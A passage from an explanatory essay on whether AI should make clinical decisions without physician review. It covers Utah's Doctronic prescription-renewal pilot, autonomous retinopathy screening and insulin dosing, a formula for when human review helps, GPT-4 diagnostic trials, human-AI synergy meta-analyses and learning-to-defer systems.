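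The argument also has a gap. Its first claim is that AI "rivals or outperforms" physicians, but the case for removing the reviewer holds only if AI is consistently better. Where the two perform equally well, the argument gives no reason to remove the doctor. The essay also applies its conclusion to humans "on" the loop, which is harder to defend. An auditor who reads a sample of last month's prescriptions can't make them worse, because the patients have already received their medication.

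The authors limit their claims to cognitive tasks. They forecast, as quoted by Axios, that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". According to the summary by epocrates, much of what such care would need does not exist yet. Insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability law are based on the assumption that a human is supervising. Physical procedures still need clinicians. The authors call their conclusion "unsettling" but probable.

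Two of them could profit if health services stopped requiring a doctor's approval. The industry newsletter Fitt Insider points out that Vinod Khosla backs OpenAI and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which sells online care. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't show they are wrong, and many of the doctors who objected also have an income to protect.

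### The replies

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a sharp split between practising physicians and AI enthusiasts. The oncologist Vinay Prasad wrote that he hadn't seen doctors this angry "since they were called providers", but he thought the central claim was "absolutely possible" and was surprised that anyone would disagree. One of his reasons was that AI has proved mathematical results that no human could. The comparison with mathematics favours AI, though, because anyone with the right software can check a proof, while the harm from a bad prescription may take months to appear or may never be traced.

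Ranji called the essay a bold prediction and urged caution, citing decades of work on improving the quality of care. The essay's five tasks are all processes, and doing them well doesn't guarantee better outcomes. This objection applies equally to doctors, so it weakens the promise of much better health more than the claim that AI would do the tasks better.

The venture capital firm a16z also questioned whether current benchmarks prove that AI works in real medicine, according to Fitt Insider. The firm invests heavily in AI and has no obvious reason to protect doctors' jobs.

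Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a wider role for AI delays the necessary discussion of how to use and pay for it. He and his critics could agree to test AI autonomy one task at a time, starting where a mistake would do little harm.

### Eye screening and insulin

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. Many miss them because they require a separate trip to a specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system to give a screening result for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at the family doctor's clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year.

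*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten US sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. Specificity was 90.7% and sensitivity was 87.2%, so the software missed about one in eight patients whose disease needed a referral.

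The software's mistakes usually do little harm, and that limited harm justifies letting it work unchecked as much as its accuracy does. The disease usually develops slowly, and a patient with a false negative should be tested again in a year. A false positive leads only to an eye examination, which guidelines recommend for people with diabetes anyway.

These systems can still have trouble in ordinary clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede and colleagues, 2020) followed a Google system in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because of the lighting. Rejecting a blurred image is the safe choice, but the patient may then have to travel to a specialist she didn't need to see.

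The second example is insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes. Patients who start long-acting insulin usually begin on a low dose and raise it in steps until their morning blood sugar is in the right range. The rule for each step is simple, but in ordinary care a patient may wait weeks for somebody to apply it. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave half of 32 patients a voice program on a smart speaker. The program asked about their blood sugar and insulin use, then told them what dose to take under a protocol a clinician had set.

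Patients with the program reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days. With ordinary care the median was more than 56 days, because at least half of those patients hadn't reached their optimal dose when the eight-week trial ended. By then, 13 of the 16 patients with the program had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 without it.

The trial was very small, and it compared the program with ordinary care, which was slow. A nurse who telephoned every day might have done just as well, but few clinics can afford one. The program's advantage was that it was always available to apply a rule. It did not need better judgement than a doctor, because a clinician had already decided what should happen at each level of blood sugar. The clinician's limits matter more here than in eye screening because too much insulin can be dangerous within hours.

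Neither example involves a computer forming a broad view of a patient, so they lend little support to the *JAMA* essay's larger claim. Renewing a prescription is a somewhat harder test because, although the drug and dose have already been chosen, somebody has to judge whether they are still right.

### Utah's legal waiver

In January 2026, people in Utah could start renewing some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) calls the pilot a "precedent-shattering milestone" because state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals.

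Utah allowed it through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme under which officials can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox, and the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties had signed by 24 October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. The state's licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline the doctor named on a renewal merely for relying on the AI. Patients keep their right to sue.

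According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under a human physician's licence. A doctor is therefore still formally the prescriber, but in the later phases she may see only the protocol that the AI follows and never the request.

The waiver covers only state law. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the FDA for permission. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

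The AI can renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 drugs, including common ones for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Each renewal can supply 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose, and the list contains no controlled substances (drugs such as opioids, which the law restricts because people misuse them). The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) adds that the list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

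The list does not follow the last exclusion strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that it includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposes that patients taking certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone should have recent test results on file. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache remedy containing butalbital from the list.

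The plan is to withdraw doctors gradually:

| Phase | Renewals | When a doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 in each drug group | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, for every renewal |
| 3 | All later ones | Afterwards, for a monthly sample of 5–10% |

Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients in total. The state tightened this to require 250 renewals for each group of drugs. There are nine groups (Deseret News, 2026), so doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance if every group moves to the next phase. The state must also approve each group's move. The original agreement says that Doctronic will measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum rate.

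In phase one, a human reviews every renewal, so the pilot begins with delayed approval. The AI becomes autonomous only in phase two.

### Amlodipine as an automatic renewal

Suppose the amlodipine patient lives in Utah and the drugs in her group have reached phase three. She opens the website on a Sunday evening. Doctronic charges $4, plus the cost of the tablets. Under the agreement, she proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. The software compares the label with her record in Surescripts, a national network of prescription and pharmacy data, and both list a dose of 10 mg. If the record showed a newer prescription with a different dose, the case would go to a doctor.

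The pharmacy record should show that the patient moved from 5 mg to 10 mg two months ago. This gives the AI a small advantage over AMIE, which could get information about a dose change only from the patient.

The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has allergies, new symptoms or side effects. If she says her ankles have swollen, it should stop, because the agreement requires it to refer a patient to a doctor when her condition suggests a complication of the medicine. Only a physician may change the dose, so the AI can renew the same tablets or refer her, but it can't go back to 5 mg, even if it has correctly worked out that the higher dose caused the swelling.

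Limiting the AI to these two answers makes the task much safer, because a wrong referral usually causes only a delay. That delay can still do some harm if a patient runs out of amlodipine while waiting for the doctor, because she then stops it suddenly. A wrong renewal is more serious. Suppose the patient blames the hot weather for her swollen ankles and says she has no side effects, so the AI sends 90 more days of 10 mg to the pharmacy. If heart failure is causing the swelling, her diagnosis may be delayed by three months.

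The wording of the AI's questions therefore matters a lot. The AI would miss her if it asked "Any side effects?" but would probably detect the problem if it asked "Have your feet or ankles been swelling?" The agreement calls for a targeted review of symptoms related to the drug, which ought to include the question about swelling.

The loop diuretic furosemide is also on the list. If a doctor has already prescribed it for the swollen ankles, the AI could renew both drugs every few months. Each renewal would look reasonable by itself, and the prescribing cascade would continue without anyone reviewing it.

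A busy clinic might do no better. The state's memorandum describes ordinary practices where a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests and barely looks at each one. If that clinician approves the amlodipine without contacting the patient, she won't hear about the swollen ankles. A program that asks every patient about swelling could easily catch more cases than she does. This is the best argument for automatic renewal, and it holds even if the AI is no better than a careful doctor.

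### The early results

The state has published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

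| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case on (280) | 87 | 193 |

The 65 requests in the top right, about 6.5% of the total, matter most for autonomy. In these cases, the AI would have renewed the prescription but the physician would not have done so yet.

The table also shows that 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because physicians were willing to renew 742 of the 1,000 prescriptions. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Physicians wanted more information in the other 258 cases, and the AI held back 193 of these (75%) but missed 65.

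Renewing the requests that were held back would probably not have hurt most of those 65 patients. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that Doctronic had rated the risk in every reported disagreement as somewhere between none and "minor-to-moderate". The state had heard of no serious safety incidents.

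Doctronic prefers another figure, 97% agreement. A comment posted on Human Progress explains that at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it recommended renewal. If the second physician looked at the cases that the first had held back, she must have agreed with the AI in about two thirds of them.

A second opinion is useful because some of the first physicians may have been too cautious. But the AI gets credit if either physician agrees, so adding a second physician can only raise its score. A third might raise it to 99% without any change in the AI. If both physicians had to agree, the score could not be above 91%.

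The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, gives a fairer comparison. Reviewers reportedly agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which suggests that much of the 9% is ordinary disagreement between doctors.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the renewals were safe, because the physicians judged each request from the information the AI had gathered. If the amlodipine patient never mentioned her ankles, the AI and the physician would both have approved the renewal, and the case would count as a success. Testing the safety of renewals requires following the patients afterwards and comparing them with similar people who renewed in the usual way.

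### The data to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and published its findings with the radio station KUER in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter, compared with 72% in the early data. The two figures may measure different things, since a patient might give up halfway or ask for a drug that isn't on the list.

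In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals the AI completed, they would make up a little over 2%. The state was only then starting to check the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians.

Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events. Even if none of the 600 renewals caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 200. Under the agreement, the company has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who goes to hospital with heart failure may not think to tell Doctronic.

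At this pace, the pilot may end before it tests much autonomy. If only the renewals that the AI completed count towards the 250 in each group, reaching 2,250 would take almost three years, the longest the state says a pilot can last. A popular group, such as heart and blood-pressure drugs, could move on much sooner. It is unclear whether any group had reached phase two by December 2026. The agreement's first year ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

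### The licensing board's objections

The doctors and physician assistants on the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a new assessment of the dose, the side effects, any new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

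The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also complained that the 11 board members (of 14) who signed the letter should have raised the matter in a public meeting.

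The state's main point was a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board was mostly worried about what would come after it. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were reviewing the renewals for now, but objected to the goal of letting them go ahead without a physician's approval. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), also denied that renewal is a low-risk administrative task.

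The board's argument also assumes that doctors make a proper assessment at each renewal. Many do, but the state can point to those who approve renewals without one. Neither side has produced good figures on how often ordinary renewals miss something important, so nobody can say whether the AI's 6.5% is better or worse.

### Should the AI have to see the patient's record?

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues (2026) write, in an article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Surescripts, for example, can show which drugs a patient has been collecting, but not her blood pressure, her kidney tests or a note from last month saying that a doctor suspected heart failure.

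The state's May memorandum describes three ways of dealing with this. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it had obtained the patient's record from another provider or the patient had agreed to a free video or telephone appointment with one of its clinicians. Under the middle option, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps, but the patient could refuse both if she gave a reason. The third option was to change nothing. The Office recommended the middle option.

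The memorandum's argument is based on access to care. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule would exclude many of the people who need the service most. The memorandum also notes that pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can already give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's records. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 people in the US die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

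The Office concedes in the memorandum that this comparison has weak points. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, but the AI has only what she types. Old test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot's patients have. The Office responds that the list already leaves out the drugs for which the patient's record would matter most. That claim is hard to reconcile with the blood tests it wants for several drugs still on the list.

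A compromise would be to set the rule drug by drug. For an antihistamine, the pharmacy record is probably enough. For amlodipine, a recent blood-pressure reading would be very useful, and the patient could take one at home or at the pharmacy. The memorandum already does this in part. For apixaban, a blood thinner, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about 90 days, and reviews twice a year after that.

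### From renewals to diagnosis

Utah has approved other pilots, although Doctronic's has not yet shown what happens without advance approval. Legion Health can renew certain psychiatric drugs for stable patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* lists suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy among the reasons for sending a request straight to a clinician. August AI has a third renewal pilot. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. Doctronic has also been in talks with Arizona and Wyoming, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

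Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting its AI diagnose mild acne and choose a cream from an approved list, which is a bigger job than deciding whether a patient should have the same tablets again. The Office says it becomes less willing to test an AI as the harm from a wrong answer becomes greater and harder to undo. Acne cream meets that standard more easily than some of the heart drugs on Doctronic's list.

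Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low risk. She worries more about "scope creep", in which officials approve a modest use of AI and soon find they have allowed a much larger one. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports her complaint that there was little information about how well the system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation after launch. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

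## Whether a clinician with a computer does better than either alone

If Utah's pilot reaches its later phases, doctors will stop approving renewals in advance. What patients lose, if anything, will depend on how much the doctors' review was helping. Many people in medicine assume that a doctor and a computer together must do better than either alone. That belief comes from a well-known but weaker principle.

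### Friedman's theorem

In 2009 Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" for biomedical informatics, the study of how to use information in health and medicine. The theorem is that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person without it. Friedman asserted this but didn't prove it. According to *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026), he wanted to turn the field's attention from automation towards helping people think.

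Friedman's theorem compares a doctor using a computer with a doctor working alone, but not with a computer working alone. If a doctor scores 70 on a test, a program scores 90, and the two together score 80, the theorem holds, but the patient would be better off with the program alone.

People often remember Friedman's theorem as a stronger claim. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* states it as the pair outperforming "either alone", and says that recent AI results contradict it. Those results do contradict the stronger claim, but Friedman didn't make that claim.

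Payne and colleagues would like to adopt an extended version of the stronger claim, that a health system that keeps learning and "continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration" will outperform humans or AI alone. Requiring continuous optimization makes the claim close to true by definition, because a system that found the best division of labour could choose to give all the work to the AI, and so could never do worse than AI alone. The paper is a viewpoint without data, so it is not evidence that anyone has built such a system.

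*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" to mean that a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and "human–AI synergy" to mean that the two together do better than either alone. If the law requires a doctor to decide, a hospital choosing software only needs to know whether there is augmentation, but anyone deciding whether to keep the doctor's approval at all needs to know whether there is synergy.

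### When review helps

Some simple algebra shows what a reviewer has to do to be useful. Let *a* be the probability that the computer's advice is right. The reviewer puts right a share *c* of the wrong advice (the correction rate) and changes a share *f* of the right advice for the worse (the spoiling rate). Then:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term is the share of cases in which the advice was right and the reviewer kept it, and the second is the share in which the advice was wrong and she corrected it. Without her, accuracy would be *a*, so review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, meaning that she corrects more errors than she introduces.

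Suppose a computer handles 1,000 requests like the amlodipine patient's and is right about 900 of them (*a* = 0.90). The reviewer changes 5% of the right answers, or 45, to wrong ones. Accuracy then falls to 0.885 if she corrects 30% of the 100 wrong answers, and rises to 0.915 if she corrects 60%. It stays at 0.90 if she corrects 45%, because she then fixes as many answers as she gets wrong.

The break-even point rises steeply as the computer gets better:

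| Computer's accuracy | Share of its errors the reviewer must correct to break even, if she spoils 5% of its right answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | Impossible |

So a reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre program can worsen those of a good one, even if she is just as skilled at reviewing. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors made by the program in the bottom row improves its results only if she changes fewer than 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

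The reviewer's own diagnostic accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. The final accuracy is her own if she ignores the program, and the program's if she approves all its answers. To improve on a program that is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to make a given right answer wrong. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's diagnoses fell far short of this, making 13 worse and 4 better.

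However, the formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful. The reviewer who corrects only 30% of the errors lowers accuracy to 0.885, but she may still leave patients better off as a group. Perhaps ten of the 30 patients she helps have heart failure, and the program would have sent them away with more tablets. Perhaps most of the 45 she gets wrong have an unnecessary blood test. With these numbers, review is worthwhile if the average mistake she corrects would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as the average mistake she introduces.

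A reviewer could also raise accuracy and still harm patients, if she corrected many trivial errors but wrongly decided against a few urgent referrals. To decide whether to keep the reviewer, a health service needs to know which mistakes she corrects, which she adds, and what else she could have done with the time.

### Three trials with GPT-4

The experiment that did most to challenge the old assumption is now dated, because it used GPT-4. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The cases came from real patients and already included the history, examination and test results. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed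 the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps.

Goh's group then ran a similar trial on management, meaning what to do for the patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) assigned 92 physicians to work on five cases with or without GPT-4. The physicians received information about each case in stages, as they would with a real patient.

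The third trial tested whether a better design would help. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring from 2024 with 70 new clinicians. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a sort of discussion partner. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of every diagnosis. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other answered first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise.

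| | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 (50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 2025 (92 physicians) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 2026, AI first (27 clinicians) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Diagnosis, 2026, clinician first (43 clinicians) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The top row gives medians and the others give averages. The abstract of the 2026 paper gives 90% for the AI alone, which is apparently its median. In the 2026 trial, the 75% is the clinician-first group's score before they saw the AI's opinion.

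None of the groups with AI scored higher than the AI alone. The two later trials supported Friedman's original claim, but the first was inconclusive because the 2-point difference could have been anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

The well-known 92% in the top row is GPT-4's score for thorough written reasoning, not how often it was right, so 0.92 is not the right value for *a* in the formula above. Of the scale's 19 points, 12 are for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses, and two are for the final diagnosis. A good doctor who writes tersely loses points on this scale that a language model would easily get. On the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those without it, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.7 to 2.8.

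The comparison was also a little unfair to the physicians. Goh and colleagues refined the prompt for the AI-alone runs in advance, while the physicians wrote their own, and more than a quarter of them had used GPT-4 once or never. Nobody knows how much this mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions because these contradicted their first impressions.

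Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had chosen and summarised the facts in every case, which is a large part of the work of diagnosis. Somebody has to examine the patient and ask the right question before a written case can include "both ankles swollen, pressing leaves a dent, no breathlessness".

In the management trial, physicians using GPT-4 improved to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Management questions often have no single right answer. The paper gives the example of a 2 cm lump found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, and occasional scans may be best for someone who is dying of something else. The trial didn't detect a benefit from adding physicians to GPT-4, even though they might be expected to help a lot with such questions. The difference between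 physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone was under one point, with an uncertainty of 7 to 9 points either way.

Physicians with GPT-4 did better than physicians without AI, but the scores probably overstate the gain. Graders gave credit for good ideas and took nothing off for bad ones, which favours long answers. When the scores were adjusted for length, the gain fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. In a separate rating of harm, 7.7% of answers from physicians with GPT-4 were judged to be ones that could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from those without.

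### Who should go first

The 2026 trial suggests that design partly explains the disappointing result in 2024. The cases, the scoring and the scores of unaided clinicians were almost the same in both trials, but in 2026 clinicians gained 7 to 10 points from the AI, mostly by giving fewer very bad answers. The clinicians in the later trial also had more experience with chatbots, which may explain some of the difference.

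The overall scores don't show whether the clinician or the AI should go first, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

In the clinician-first group, the score on those two parts rose in 52 cases after the clinician saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12, nearly always by a single point. In this group, the computer was reviewing the clinician's answers. The formula works just as well with the roles swapped, and the computer had more to correct because the clinicians started from a lower score. The counts are therefore good evidence of augmentation, but they don't show whether a clinician improves on the AI.

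A second opinion is also less useful if the second adviser has heard the first. The clinicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to disregard these answers, but they sometimes influenced it anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who types "I think this is amlodipine swelling, do you agree?" may just get her own opinion back. Designers could fix this by having the AI write its list before it sees hers.

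An AI's opinion can sway doctors too, and Everett and colleagues suspect that it is more persuasive when it comes first. But some clinicians challenged the AI. One noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever when the case recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F, and the AI withdrew the claim.

The form of the advice also matters, and it made a large difference in a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Physicians' accuracy was 5 points higher with a standard answer from the language model and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but either gain could have been due to chance.

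Some researchers have found that a clinician and an AI together do better than the AI alone. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, describes a study by Lam and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which physicians' input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. The number of cases and the clinicians' experience limit the result, as the article acknowledges, but it is still a useful counterexample to the idea that doctors can only hinder an AI.

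### What the pooled studies compared

The largest body of evidence on synergy comes mostly from outside medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from reading medical images to spotting fake hotel reviews, and the participants included doctors, students and people hired online.

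To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the pair did better than people alone by 0.64, which is augmentation, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no synergy.

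The average conceals a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better than people, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer, and they illustrate this with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
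|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on the hotel reviews and the birds. With the hotel reviews, people overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected its mistakes. With the birds, the AI alone got 27 in 100 wrong, but a person and the AI together got only 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes, or 63%. Doctors can therefore hope to improve on an AI in the parts of medicine where they are still better than it, though those parts are shrinking.

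This split is one of the main supports for the *JAMA* essay's argument that AI alone will overtake AI-aided doctors. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay combines it with the 92% and 76% figures from 2024 and makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians. The inference is reasonable, but the pooled experiments ended in mid-2023, and few of them resemble a doctor treating a patient over several visits.

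Berger, Burton and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (September 2026). They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants could not learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the papers included groups that received such feedback.

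Groups that received feedback tended to do better. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With feedback and explanations, the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. This may be because an explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not it is right, and people need to see some convincing advice fail before they become more careful. But none of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

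It isn't obvious which kind of experiment is closer to a clinic. A doctor works with the same program for years, which should help her learn. But if she approves a renewal for a patient whose swollen ankles turn out to be heart failure, the patient may go to another hospital and the doctor may never find out. Berger and colleagues accept that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A health service that wants its reviewers to improve would have to tell them what happened to their patients.

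Reviews confined to medicine offer less evidence about synergy. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025, and 86% of them reported some benefit. That benefit could be in any outcome measured, including whether clinicians liked the software. Only 86 of the 140 studies compared clinicians with and without AI. Of these, 67 were diagnostic studies, and only 36 of the 67 also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to detect synergy.

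Most of the studies measured only the decision. Strong and colleagues counted 26 studies on treatment and planning, and only four of those measured what happened to patients. One of the four was a randomised trial of asthma software, which measured the number of asthma attacks.

Few studies of clinicians using language models can be pooled. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies. Two gave combined scores for diagnosis and management, with a pooled gain of 4.9 points for clinicians with AI. But a new study's result might fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, a range too wide to be a useful forecast. In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI didn't always beat it.

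### Sending each case to the better of the two

In nearly all of this research, including more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person makes the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's answer. The alternative is to divide the cases, so that the computer decides the ones it is more likely to get right and the clinician decides the rest. Computer scientists call this learning to defer.

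Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 patients with swollen ankles have a straightforward story and 200 have a complicated one, with asthma, several drugs or a little breathlessness. The computer is better at the first group and the doctor at the second:

| | Straightforward (800) | Complicated (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer decides all | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 |
| Doctor decides all | 704 (88%) | 170 (85%) | 874 |
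| Computer decides the first group, doctor the second | 760 | 170 | 930 |

Splitting the patients between the doctor and the computer is more accurate than using either alone, although the doctor is less accurate than the computer overall and sees only a fifth of the patients. She can't change any of the computer's 760 right answers to wrong ones, because she never sees them.

The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If the program recognised only half of the complicated cases and also sent the doctor 100 straightforward ones by mistake, the total would be 908, still a little better than the computer alone. But if the sorting were much worse than that, the advantage would disappear.

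A well-known early system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023. As *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it, one AI reads a medical image and gives a confidence score, and a second AI uses that score to decide whether to accept the reading or hand the case to a clinician. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, says CoDoC showed that this approach can improve accuracy and reduce workload.

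The same paper distinguishes deferral from having the computer hand over every case it is uncertain about. Some of those cases may be just as hard for a person. A blurred photograph of the retina, for instance, is no clearer to an ophthalmologist. A good sorting program therefore has to estimate how well both the person and the computer would do, and it needs records of both. *MPD²-Router* also chooses which expert should get the case.

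Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested a version in which the program could decide by itself, pass the case to a person, or pass it on with the AI's guidance. The third option is useful when a person would do better with advice than without it. On chest X-rays that several human readers had already interpreted, choosing among these options for each X-ray was more accurate than people alone, the AI alone, or people who always had the AI's guidance. The result held up on two larger collections.

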